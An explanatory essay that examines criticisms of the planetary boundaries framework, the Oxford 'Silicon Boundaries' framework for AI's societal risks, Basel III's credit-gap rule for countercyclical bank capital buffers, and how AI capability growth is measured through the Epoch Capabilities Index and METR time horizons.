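Most of the nine processes have no known global threshold, and this has drawn the most persistent criticism. *The Planetary Boundaries Hypothesis* (Nordhaus, Shellenberger and Blomqvist, 2012), from the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank in California, argued that six of the nine lack one: land use, biodiversity loss, nitrogen, freshwater use, aerosols and chemical pollution. Apart from their effects on the climate, these processes do their damage locally or regionally, so the think tank considers a global limit on them arbitrary.

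Brook and colleagues (2013) explain in *Does the terrestrial biosphere have planetary tipping points?* why life on land is unlikely to have a planetary tipping point. For the whole planet to tip at once, either every region must respond in the same way to the same pressure, or a collapse on one continent must spread to the others. They found neither likely. If 100 lakes turn from clear to murky at different levels of pollution, evenly spread from 1 to 100, the number of murky lakes rises in a straight line as pollution increases, even though each lake has a sharp threshold.

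Rockström, Richardson and Steffen replied to this criticism in 2017, in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework*. They said the framework had never required global thresholds and does not place a boundary at the threshold even where one probably exists. They had included processes without a likely global threshold because these help keep the whole system stable. Forests and soils, for example, absorb carbon, so their loss pushes the climate closer to its own thresholds.

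They are right about the definition. The 2009 paper already classed land use as a process without a known global threshold. But the misreading was easy to make, because its abstract warned that crossing boundaries could be catastrophic "due to the risk of crossing thresholds".

The complaint that the numbers are arbitrary still applies to boundaries on variables that have no threshold. When a threshold exists, evidence about its location limits where the boundary can reasonably be set. Without one, damage grows as the variable rises, and the evidence does not favour 15 per cent of land under crops over 12 or 18. A cautious society may still want a limit, just as a town may want a speed limit on a road where no particular speed suddenly becomes deadly, but it should defend that limit as a judgement about acceptable damage.

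### Extinctions and ecological ignorance

Montoya, Donohue and Pimm made the sharpest attack on the biodiversity boundary in *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity*, which provoked the 2017 reply. They wrote that neither theory nor data support the existence of a biodiversity level below which ecosystems stop functioning properly. They also feared bad policy, because governments that believe nature is safe up to some limit may stop caring about the details, as though "ecological ignorance is bliss".

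Rockström, Richardson and Steffen replied that individual ecosystems do have tipping points and that they had never claimed one for biodiversity worldwide, though they also cited work suggesting that a worldwide one may exist. On policy, they noted that species were dying out at 10 to 100 times the boundary rate, so getting back inside the boundary would require transforming farming, forestry and fishing, and they argued that governments that achieved this would be unlikely to abandon it soon afterwards. They added that Montoya and colleagues praised an international target of protecting 17 per cent of the land, which invites complacency in the same way and is much easier to meet.

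The answer on policy is convincing while the world is so far beyond the boundary. It would be less convincing for a country that was well within its limit and wanted to justify using up the rest.

The control variable is harder to defend. Rockström and colleagues used the extinction rate as a stopgap because, they admitted, science could not yet measure what biodiversity does for the planet. The rate counts every species equally, although losing a reef-building coral can matter far more than losing a rare beetle. Steffen and colleagues added an index of how abundant wild populations remain. They set the boundary at 90 per cent, with a zone of uncertainty down to 30 per cent because so little evidence connected the index to the state of the planet. Researchers had applied it only to southern Africa. Eight years later, Richardson and colleagues replaced the index with a measure based on plant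 growth.

### Water in the wrong place

A global total for freshwater use lets unused water in one basin offset a shortage in another, just as an arithmetic mean lets high values offset low ones. In 2009 people consumed about 2,600 cubic kilometres of river, lake and groundwater a year, well below the boundary of 4,000. Yet Rockström and colleagues reported in the same paper that about a quarter of the world's river basins ran dry before reaching the sea.

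In *A planetary boundary on freshwater use is misleading* (2017), the hydrologist Maik Heistermann argued that nobody had shown how failures in separate river basins could add up to a planetary collapse, so any number for a planetary freshwater boundary was premature. He thought using such a boundary in policy was dangerous because it implies that people can make up for damage to one river by sparing another.

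The framework's scientists had already conceded part of this. In 2015 Steffen and colleagues added limits for each river basin, such as withdrawing no more than 25 per cent of a river's average flow in months when it runs low. Heistermann replied that they had given no new evidence of a link between basins and the planet. The 2023 revision replaced the global volume with the share of land on which river flow or soil moisture departs from its pre-industrial range. Globaïa put that share at about 23 per cent for river flow and 22 per cent for soil moisture in 2026, and the freshwater boundary now counts as crossed.

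With a measure of disturbed area, wet regions no longer cancel out dry ones. Heistermann's demand for a mechanism is still only partly met. Rockström and colleagues had described how clearing the Amazon could reduce rainfall as far away as Asia, but this atmospheric link between regions falls far short of showing that the planet reaches a limit once a particular share of land is disturbed.

The global grade for aerosols still hides regional problems. Globaïa reports 0.32 for South Asia, above the regional boundary of 0.25, but grades aerosols as within their boundary because the global measure is low. An AI dashboard that reported a worldwide average for something such as hospital cybersecurity would hide undefended hospitals in the same way.

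### Who draws a global line

Political scientists have raised objections that better measurement cannot answer. *The Boundaries of the Planetary Boundary Framework* (Biermann and Kim, 2020) reviews the arguments that deciding what is safe is a political act, and that a single limit for humanity ignores the differences between those who cause the damage and those who suffer it. All 29 scientists who signed the 2009 paper worked at institutions in Europe, the United States or Australia. A limit on farmland or fertiliser has different consequences for a country that still needs to grow more food.

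The framework's scientists mostly agree that values are involved. They said so in 2009, and in 2015 they described the choice of how societies should develop as political and left fairness out of the framework. They say that they identify the limits and let others decide how to live within them. But by putting every boundary at the safe end of its zone, they have already decided how much risk is acceptable. Someone who would accept more risk in exchange for cheaper food would put the boundaries elsewhere without disputing any of the science.

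*Safe and just Earth system boundaries*, which Rockström co-wrote and *Nature* published in 2023, offers a partial remedy. It sets one limit to keep the planet stable and another to protect people from significant harm, then adopts the stricter. For climate and aerosols, the limit that protects people is stricter. Readers can see whether a boundary was set for the planet's stability or for people's safety, although somebody still has to decide what harm counts as significant.

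Describing planetary boundaries as precautionary choices rather than thresholds helps scientists respond to critics who expect a tipping point for each boundary, but it exposes them to criticism over who made those choices.

### Silicon Boundaries

The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group and Theia Finance Labs launched their version of the planetary boundaries framework for AI in March 2026. The Oxford group's *Silicon Boundaries* defines a Silicon Boundary as a threshold beyond which the contribution of AI and related technologies to instability in society outweighs their benefits. The idea is that societies need conditions such as trust between people, working institutions and reasonable health to function, and that AI can erode these conditions if its use exceeds what a society can absorb.

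The current version has 45 boundaries in nine categories:

- information integrity and shared reality
- social cohesion
- political stability
- economic participation
- physical and mental health
- safety and security
- financial stability
- rights and dignity
- environmental sustainability

Thomä and Caldecott's launch report, *Understanding, anticipating, and managing the societal instability*, listed "over thirty" items, ranging from job losses and addictive design to AI agents that multiply faster than institutions can monitor them.

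None of the 45 boundaries has a numerical threshold yet. One diagram in the launch report places 1.5°C of global warming opposite a row of question marks for screen time, digital services and computing power. In early December 2026, the project's website said that work to define thresholds and develop indicators was still under way. Experts are to score the boundaries later in the three-year programme, according to the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026). Rockström and colleagues, by contrast, put numbers on seven of their nine boundaries in their first paper. For now, Silicon Boundaries is a list of topics for a dashboard. That is useful for writing a theoretical framework, but no one can yet say whether a society has crossed any of the boundaries.

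The criticism about tipping points applies more strongly here than to the original framework. Rockström and colleagues separated processes with a known global threshold from those without one. Thomä and Caldecott write of a social "tipping point" when discussing loneliness, which raises the risk of death by 26 per cent, about as much as smoking 15 cigarettes a day. More widespread loneliness would be a terrible harm, but those figures are no evidence of a sudden change, since twice as many lonely people would mean roughly twice as many extra deaths.

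The objection to global totals has less force because the Oxford group says boundaries differ between societies. The objection would apply fully if anyone expressed the limits as a worldwide amount of computing.

### Counting benefits

The planetary framework does not account for benefits. For example, the nitrogen boundary leaves out the fact that nitrogen fertiliser feeds billions of people. Silicon Boundaries includes benefits in the definition, which seems a fairer way to treat a technology that may cure diseases, but doing so creates two difficulties.

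The point where harm overtakes benefit is a poor place for a limit. Suppose that *u* units of AI use bring a society benefits worth 12*u* and harm worth *u*², so that harm grows faster as use spreads. Harm overtakes benefit at 12 units, but the society is best off at 6, where benefits of 72 exceed harm of 36. At 11 units it is still inside the boundary, but benefits of 132 exceed harm of 121 by only 11, less than a third of the net benefit at 6 units. A tipping point, if there is one, could lie anywhere on the scale, at 4 units or at 20. The definition does not distinguish between the point where harm overtakes benefit, the point where the society is best off and the tipping point. Some of the group's wording could also refer to the harm and benefit of each additional unit, which would put the boundary at 6, so the builders need to say which they mean.

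The other difficulty is that gains can offset losses. To say that benefits outweigh a loss of trust, someone has to put both on a common scale. A large enough rise in national income could then keep a society officially inside its boundary even if its elections stopped working. Ravallion's figure of 51 cents for a year of life came from a trade-off that nobody had examined, and here there would be up to 45 such trade-offs. The gains and losses may also fall on different people. Biermann and Kim's question about who draws the line is therefore harder to answer for AI than for nitrogen.

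The Oxford group lets investors form their own views, with a tool that turns their answers to fifteen questions into a statement of beliefs. This makes disagreement explicit, but it also means that two investors could place the same country on opposite sides of a boundary.

The AI framework's safe operating space has a floor as well as a ceiling, whereas the planetary framework has no floor. Below the floor, a society uses too little AI and suffers losses, which include forgone benefits and "stranded capital built for greater use". Forgone medical advances belong on a dashboard, but a public dashboard should leave out stranded capital, which makes sense as a category for investors, the framework's main audience. If companies build twice as many data centres as people turn out to want, their shareholders lose money, but it would be odd to conclude that society has left its safe operating space.

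### Computing power as the new carbon

Thomä and Caldecott compare computing power with carbon, using the "carbon bubble" as their model. Financial analysts argued in the early 2010s that if the world can burn only a limited amount of carbon, and energy companies own reserves several times larger, much of what those companies own is worthless. The launch report reproduces a budget of 565 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for 2011 to 2050. By analogy, if society can absorb only so much computing, part of the planned investment in data centres will be lost, in what the report calls a "Silicon Bubble".

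The carbon argument works because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from. The effect of an hour of computing depends on its use, since a hospital can use it to read scans and a criminal can use it to clone voices. Software improvements further weaken the link between computing and its effects. If the computing needed for a given task halves every year, a fixed ceiling on computing permits eight times as much of that task after three years.

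Thomä and Caldecott acknowledge much of this. They write that the relationship between computing and harm is less linear than it is for carbon, that it depends on how people deploy the technology, and that limits on personal use may make sense even while computing for healthcare expands. These are good reasons to reject computing as the control variable. It can still be a useful indicator of growth, since companies must build data centres before they can use them. But the 2009 criteria require a variable to track its process robustly, and total computing does not track loneliness, job losses or cyberattacks well enough to set a limit for any of them.

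The framework also covers social media, screen use and robotics. If teenagers' mental health worsens, a dashboard builder would have to separate the effect of AI from that of phones before using the indicator as evidence about AI.

### Thresholds that move

The Oxford group sees one crucial difference from planetary boundaries, which is that AI thresholds can change. Better regulation, training and institutions widen the safe operating space, and weaker ones narrow it. The group considers climate thresholds to be fixed by physics, and cites 1.5 and 2 degrees as clear examples.

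This contrast confuses thresholds with chosen limits. Rockström and colleagues described the 2-degree limit as a product of science, value judgements and political realism. Planetary boundaries also move, because their positions depend partly on how well societies can cope. Each position assumes that no other boundary has been crossed, but seven have been. Richardson and colleagues cite evidence that crossing one boundary can make risk rise more steeply at another.

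Still, the group is right that protection matters more for AI, and this is its most useful idea for a paired dashboard. A hypothetical city has 20 fraud investigators who can each handle 50 cases a month, so its threshold is 1,000 cases. Criminals using AI cause 800. If the city hires 10 more investigators, the threshold rises to 1,500. If it cuts the team to 12, the threshold falls to 600 and the city is past it, although criminals have done nothing new. A chart of AI use with a fixed red line would not show either change. Plotting cases and capacity as separate lines would show each change and whether the criminals or the city caused it.

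A moving threshold is also easy to abuse. After a crisis, anyone can say that society must have crossed the boundary, and after a quiet year, that safeguards must have moved it outwards. No one can disprove either claim. To prevent this, the dashboard's builders have to publish in advance how the threshold depends on measurable factors, such as the number of investigators and their caseload. Bank regulators similarly use a formula to calculate a guide for capital requirements, and some AI companies name in advance the capabilities that will require stronger safeguards.

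The limit should then sit far enough below the threshold to leave time for a response. For carbon dioxide, 100 ppm of distance amounts to more than 40 years at the recent pace. Measures of AI capability can double within months, so the distance has to allow for doublings. If *T* is the threshold, *d* the doubling time of capability and *τ* the time needed to build new protection, the highest safe limit is

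$$L = T \times 2^{-\tau/d}$$

Suppose auditors' checks work on tasks of up to 96 hours, and the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every 4 months. If better checks take a year to build, task length will double three times in that period, so the limit is 96 / 2³ = 12 hours. Agents that complete 24-hour tasks have already passed this limit, even though the existing checks still catch their serious errors.

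## The credit gap that sets banks' capital buffers

Bank regulators already have a rule that turns a measure of growth into a required safety margin. Under Basel III, the international banking standards that followed the financial crisis of 2007–09, authorities can make banks hold extra capital when lending in a country has grown unusually fast. Capital is funding from a bank's owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators call this extra capital the countercyclical capital buffer and set it as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, which are a bank's loans and investments counted in proportion to their riskiness.

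The method comes from the Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010). The committee, an international group of bank supervisors, wanted banks to build up capital during a lending boom and draw on it in the bust, so that they could take losses and still lend. It saw slowing the boom as a side benefit.

### From lending to a required buffer

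The calculation starts with the credit-to-GDP ratio, which is all lending to households and non-financial companies divided by a year's national income. It includes foreign loans and bonds as well as loans from domestic banks, so it still counts borrowing that shifts from those banks to other lenders. *Total credit as an early warning indicator for systemic banking crises* (2013) found that this broad measure predicts crises better than bank credit alone. A measure of AI use that covered only the largest companies' products would similarly miss people who run open models on their own machines.

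Credit tends to grow faster than income over decades as financial systems develop, so a high ratio isn't alarming in itself. The committee therefore compares the ratio with its own long-run trend, which it estimates with a Hodrick-Prescott filter. The filter draws a smooth line *μ* through the ratio *c* by minimising

$$\sum_t (c_t-\mu_t)^2+\lambda\sum_t\big[(\mu_{t+1}-\mu_t)-(\mu_t-\mu_{t-1})\big]^2$$

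The first sum penalises distance from the data and the second penalises bends in the line. The committee sets *λ* at 400,000, which penalises bends heavily and suits credit cycles about four times as long as ordinary business cycles. It also uses a one-sided version of the filter, in which the trend for any quarter depends only on data up to that quarter, so a supervisor at the time could have calculated the same figure. *Mind the Basel Gap* (Lof and Jylhä, 2019) showed that the resulting gap is nearly equivalent to the change in the ratio over the previous four years.

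The credit-to-GDP gap *g* is the ratio minus the trend, in percentage points. The guide buffer *b*, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, is

$$b=\begin{cases}0 & g<2\\[2pt] 2.5\times\dfrac{g-2}{10-2} & 2\le g\le 10\\[2pt] 2.5 & g>10\end{cases}$$

A gap of 6 is halfway between the two thresholds, so it gives 2.5 × 4/8 = 1.25 per cent. The table applies the rule to the committee's figures for the United Kingdom.

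| Quarter | Ratio (%) | Trend (%) | Gap (points) | Guide buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 Q3 | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2006 Q1 | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.31% |
| 2007 Q3, start of the crisis | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5% |
| 2009 Q1 | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

The committee chose the thresholds of 2 and 10 by looking at credit gaps before past crises. Banks get up to a year's notice of a buffer increase, so the lower threshold had to be low enough for the gap to cross it two or three years before a crisis, but high enough that banks needed no extra buffer in normal times. The upper threshold had to be low enough to require the full buffer before major crises such as Japan's in the 1990s. The range between the thresholds, like a planetary boundary's zone of uncertainty, is there because no one knows exactly where the danger begins, but here the required protection rises steadily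 across the range.

In Britain, the gap first reached 10 in the third quarter of 2006. With a year's notice, banks would not have had to hold the full buffer until the third quarter of 2007, just as the crisis began.

### Hits and false alarms

The main evidence for the gap comes from economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee. In *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011) compared possible warning indicators using data from 36 countries and 49 banking crises, though they had enough data to test the gap on only 36 of the crises. They counted a warning as correct if a crisis followed within three years.

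Two numbers describe such an indicator. The hit rate is the share of crises it signalled in advance. The false-alarm rate is the share of quarters without an approaching crisis in which it still gave a signal.

| Warn when the gap exceeds | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 38% |
| 4 | 83% | 29% |
| 6 | 75% | 21% |
| 10 | 67% | 11% |
| 14 | 42% | 5% |

A lower threshold catches more crises but causes more false alarms, and the best choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Drehmann and colleagues looked for the threshold with the clearest signal among those that caught at least two thirds of crises. For the credit gap, that threshold was 10. The other indicators did worse. Economic growth above 4.5 per cent caught 68 per cent of crises but had a false-alarm rate of 42 per cent.

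Even a false-alarm rate of 11 per cent can mean years of false alarms, because quiet quarters greatly outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose a country has one crisis every 25 years, or 100 quarters. Excluding the three years before the crisis and the two years after it leaves 80 quiet quarters. A threshold of 10 would then produce about 9 quarters of false alarm for each crisis, or a little over two years. A threshold of 2 would produce about 30, or more than seven years. The same arithmetic applies to any indicator of rare disasters, so an AI dashboard that reports a hit rate should also report how much time its users would spend responding to false alarms.

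Some of the false alarms were useful, because the test counted a warning as false if it came four years before a crisis or if the serious strain it warned of never became a full crisis. However, the committee had fitted its thresholds to many of the same crises, which makes the rule look more accurate than it is. The sample is also small. With 36 independent crises, a hit rate of 67 per cent would be compatible with a true rate of about 50 to 80 per cent. The uncertainty is greater here because the crises were not independent, as several began in 2007 and 2008.

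The gap can also miss a danger completely. It missed Germany's 2007 crisis, averaging about −11 in the year before, because German banks were exposed to lending booms in other countries. A national AI dashboard could fail in the same way if the harm came from systems used abroad.

### A trend that changes afterwards

Suppose a country's credit ratio climbs from 100 to 115 per cent in four years. Nobody can tell yet whether this is a boom or a lasting change. If the ratio stays at 115, a trend estimated ten years later will be higher over those four years, and most of the gap will disappear. If the ratio falls back, the later trend will stay low and the gap will remain.

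Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, measured the effect in American data from 1980 to 2010. They compared the gap a supervisor would have seen in each quarter with the gap from a trend fitted to the whole period. The two had opposite signs 27 per cent of the time. Typical revisions were about three quarters as large as the typical variation in the gap. Nearly all of the revision came from changes in the estimated trend, and little came from corrections to the credit and income figures.

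Most of the errors were false alarms, which could lead supervisors to raise buffers unnecessarily. When the gap was in the top tenth of its range in real time, it stayed there after revision in only 40 per cent of cases. But of the quarters that ended up in the top tenth after revision, supervisors would have spotted 91 per cent at the time. Edge and Meisenzahl estimated that a buffer of 2 per cent, imposed in response to a false alarm at the end of 2001, could have cut American bank lending by between $45 billion and $141 billion. The economy was just emerging from a recession, and at the upper figure lending would have shrunk about as much as it did after the recession of 1990–91.

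Drehmann and colleagues used the one-sided trend in their test, so their hit rates already include the errors that Edge and Meisenzahl describe. This answers part of the criticism, since a supervisor needs a signal that precedes crises more than one that matches a trend drawn later. The second American false alarm that Edge and Meisenzahl examined, from the spring of 2003, also looks better in hindsight. The Basel Committee's figures put the American gap above 6.9 in every quarter from mid-2002 until the crisis of 2007, so that alarm was four years early. The 2001 alarm is harder to defend, because a buffer then would have squeezed a weak economy nearly six years before the crisis.

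Better statistical methods might reduce the revisions. Quast studied 43 countries and found that every new quarter of data changes the trend estimated for earlier quarters, which can push buffer decisions in the wrong direction and damage a regulator's credibility. Quast recommends a filter based on changes over two years. Drehmann and Yetman (2021) also compared filters and found that an alternative performed somewhat better, but it would prevent only about one wrong policy decision in ten years.

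Any dashboard that fits a trend will have this problem. When builders recalculate old values with a new method, they should keep the original readings too. Otherwise an indicator can appear to have given a clear warning that nobody could have seen at the time.

### The wrong signal in a recession

Repullo and Saurina (2011) raised a different objection in *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer of Basel III*. They found that the gap's correlation with economic growth averaged −0.21 across seven rich countries from 1986 to 2009, and was −0.58 in Britain. A regulator who followed the guide mechanically would tend to ask for more capital when the economy was weak and less when it was strong, the opposite of what a countercyclical buffer is for.

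The gap can stay high in a downturn because companies draw on existing credit lines, which keeps lending rising for a while, and because falling national income raises the ratio of credit to income by itself. The slow-moving trend adds a further delay. Between the first and second quarters of 2009, British credit and national income both fell, yet the gap was still 21 points, so following the guide would have kept the full buffer in place during the worst recession in decades.

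Repullo and Saurina suggested using credit growth instead, which was positively correlated with economic growth in all seven countries. They also preferred to adjust banks' minimum capital requirements directly, using a formula based on economic growth. However, credit growth is a worse warning of crises than the gap. In the test by Drehmann and colleagues, a 12 per cent threshold for real credit growth predicted 67 per cent of crises, the same as the gap, but gave false alarms 22 per cent of the time, twice as often as the gap.

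Supporters of the gap reply that the buffer has a narrower purpose than smoothing the economy. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014), in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, accepted that many criticisms had merit but argued that some rested on a misunderstanding of the buffer's aim and the indicator's role. The buffer is meant to protect banks from a credit bust, and most recessions are not credit busts. In more than half of the recessions that Drehmann and colleagues examined, real credit kept growing.

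This supports using the gap to decide when to raise the buffer, but not when to lower it, and the Basel Committee never recommended the latter use. The Committee advises authorities to release the buffer promptly under stress and to consult other evidence, such as market prices and banks' losses. Drehmann and colleagues found no reliable signal for when to release it. The best of the economic indicators, a fall in credit growth below 8 per cent, appeared at the start of only 43 per cent of crises.

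An AI dashboard would need different evidence for lowering protection than for raising it. A fast rise in the number of autonomous AI agents may justify hiring more inspectors, but a slowdown would be a poor reason to dismiss the inspectors if the agents already at work were still making serious errors.

### Judgement and a standing buffer

The Basel Committee chose guided discretion. Each national authority calculates the gap in the same way and publishes the guide buffer regularly. It then sets the actual buffer using whatever other evidence it finds useful, and has to explain its decision. The common formula makes arbitrary decisions easier to spot, because anyone can ask why an authority chose zero when the guide was 2 per cent.

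Repullo and Saurina doubted that discretion would work in a crisis. A supervisor who fears bank failures will hesitate to cut capital requirements just as losses mount, and investors may read the cut as a sign that worse is coming. They expected any cut to be "too little too late". The Covid-19 pandemic was the first broad test. Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer (2020), who reviewed the buffer's design in 33 countries, report that many countries released it. That is encouraging, but the pandemic was an unusually easy case for discretion because everyone could see the shock within days, whereas a credit bust can take months to recognise.

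The release also exposed a weakness in the original design. A country with little excess credit has a guide buffer of zero, so it has nothing to release when a shock comes from outside the financial system. Several authorities have responded by setting a positive buffer in normal times, and the Basel Committee endorsed the practice as an option in 2022. The Bank of England treats 2 per cent as its normal setting, which the British buffer first reached in July 2023 and kept through 2025. Under the 2010 formula, a 2 per cent buffer corresponds to a credit gap of 8.4 percentage points. Spain introduced a buffer of 0.5 per cent in October 2025 and planned to raise it to 1 per cent in October 2026.

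A standing buffer has a cost in quiet years because banks must fund more of their lending with capital, but authorities no longer depend on spotting every danger a year in advance. They then use the gap only to decide whether to raise the buffer above its normal level, so a missed warning does less damage.

Basel's rules have also become more specific about the source of risk. Current BIS guidance covers a sectoral buffer, which applies to one kind of lending, such as home loans. Under this buffer, a bank with few home loans needs little extra capital for a housing boom. AI safeguards could target specific risks in the same way, so that a rise in AI-assisted fraud leads to stronger fraud checks.

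### No record of past AI crises

The numbers 2 and 10 are based on decades of data and dozens of banking crises, and economists still disagree about them. AI has no comparable record to show how capable systems are, or how weak oversight is, in the years before a disaster.

Drehmann and colleagues' results show what happens without such a record. They had only four crises on which to test the price of insurance against bank defaults, where an unusually low price might be a sign of complacency. The indicator caught none of the four with a threshold of 0.05 per cent a year and all of them with 0.20 per cent. A builder who chose the second threshold after the event could report a perfect hit rate that meant almost nothing. Pooling data across countries, which gave the BIS economists most of their sample, would also help less for AI. Many countries use the same few models, so one fault could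 harm all of them at once and would count as a single event.

Using the credit gap also means treating a country's usual growth in credit as sustainable and responding only to the excess, but AI capability has no such harmless trend. Suppose again that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles every 4 months. On a logarithmic scale their progress is a straight line, so its gap from trend is always zero, even while it uses up the auditors' whole margin. An AI dashboard should therefore measure the distance between capability and protection directly, and use departures from trend only to show that the pace has changed.

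Any threshold for rare and severe harms from AI will be a judgement for a long time, and no one will be able to state its hit rate honestly. Bank supervisors had a much longer record to draw on and still adopted a standing buffer. AI's shorter record strengthens the case for keeping some protection in place before any indicator crosses its threshold.

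## Measuring how fast AI capability and use grow

Economists could test the credit gap on decades of data because a loan made in 1985 counts in the same way as one made in 2005. AI researchers have no comparable series. They mostly measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Once the best models score close to the maximum, a benchmark is saturated and can't measure further progress. Many benchmarks saturate within a few years and some within months, so a dashboard needs a measure of capability that remains usable after individual benchmarks saturate.

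The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) solves this by combining many benchmarks, and the time horizon solves it by measuring tasks by how long they take humans. Neither measures how many people use AI or what they allow it to do, so a dashboard needs separate figures for deployment.

### One scale for many tests

The research group Epoch AI publishes the ECI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the approach, which resembles a technique that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

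$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m-D_b)}}$$

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. A computer searches for the values that best match all the known scores, without any information about release dates or computing power.

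Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible scores were missing. A small example shows how the method works despite these gaps. Suppose an older model scores 80 per cent on an easy test and 10 per cent on a hard one, and a newer model has taken only the hard test and scores 60 per cent. If the easy test's difficulty is set at 0 and both tests' slopes at 1, a score of *p* puts a model ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) above the difficulty of the test it took.

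The older model's capability is therefore ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Its score of 10 per cent on the hard test puts its capability 2.20 below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3.58. The newer model's capability is 0.41 above that difficulty.

| | Easy test (difficulty 0) | Hard test (difficulty 3.58) | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 80% | 10% | 1.39 |
| Newer model | 98% (predicted) | 60% | 3.99 |

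If the newer model improves until it scores 90 per cent on the hard test, its capability rises to 5.78, but its predicted score on the easy test rises only from 98.2 to 99.7 per cent. The easy test has saturated, but the series can continue without it. This is possible because the older model took both tests, and builders need such overlap whenever they add a benchmark.

But three scores are too few to determine the slopes. If the hard test's slope were 2, the same scores would put the models 1.30 apart, half the distance in the table. Epoch AI's *Methodology* therefore requires every model in the index to have at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet.

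### What a point on the index means

Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so one point is a twentieth of the difference between them. Ratios of scores are meaningless because the zero is arbitrary.

A ten-point gain on Epoch AI's capability scale raises scores more on some tests than on others. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. The two are equally difficult on the scale, but scores rise more steeply with capability on ARC-AGI. A model that moves from 140 to 150 should go from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI.

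The choice of units also affects how fast AI seems to improve. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, a straight line. Their formula for converting capability into time horizons turns the same gain into a 7.6-fold increase in time horizon every year. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has a vertical axis on which an extra unit always represents the same improvement. If so, nobody can tell from the shape of a curve whether progress is exponential.

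This objection weakens a threshold less than a growth rate. If auditors have shown that their checks fail for models above 155, the same models stay above the threshold when the axis is stretched. But a dashboard builder who wants to calculate how many months of margin remain has to assume that the trend on the chosen axis will continue.

The ECI can also help detect changes in the pace of growth. Ho and colleagues found that growth at the frontier roughly doubled in the spring of 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But on simulated data with no acceleration, their detector raised a false alarm 38 per cent of the time on average. They recommend using the detector only as a prompt for further investigation.

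The ECI is a composite index, so it has the problems of weights and compensation. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight. Strength in one field also offsets weakness in another. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. A bank worried about hacking therefore learns little from the total score. Epoch AI's *Overview* points to separate scores for software engineering and mathematics, which are more closely related to particular risks.

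For readers unfamiliar with such units, the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes nine scales based on human abilities, such as language and social interaction. Each has five levels, and AI at level 5 can simulate every aspect of the ability. Experts rate AI where no good test exists. The levels are easy to understand but coarse. The first ratings describe AI as of November 2024.

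### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, avoids abstract units by asking how long a person would take. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the task counts as 2 hours long. An AI agent then gets six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to its success rate:

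$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the human time, *β* sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks, and *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon, since *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures task difficulty. Many readers wrongly take the name to mean how long an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people. The human times come from contractors new to the project, so a two-hour task might take a regular employee much less time. A thousand one-hour problems count as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because many agents could share the work.

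*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives METR's latest figures. The time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, treating the human task times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not affect the growth rate. In the level, a factor of 2.3 equals only a little over four months of progress at the current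 pace.

However, equal proportional increases in AI time horizons are not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

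### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

Longer tasks are scarce, and timing people on them takes a lot of work. In a review of its own assumptions, METR (2026) counted about 230 tasks, none over 30 hours long, and warned that the mix of tasks often leaves horizons uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work.

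When models succeed at nearly every task in the set, too few difficult tasks remain to estimate precisely the task length at which they succeed 50 per cent of the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated this horizon at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR was calling any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

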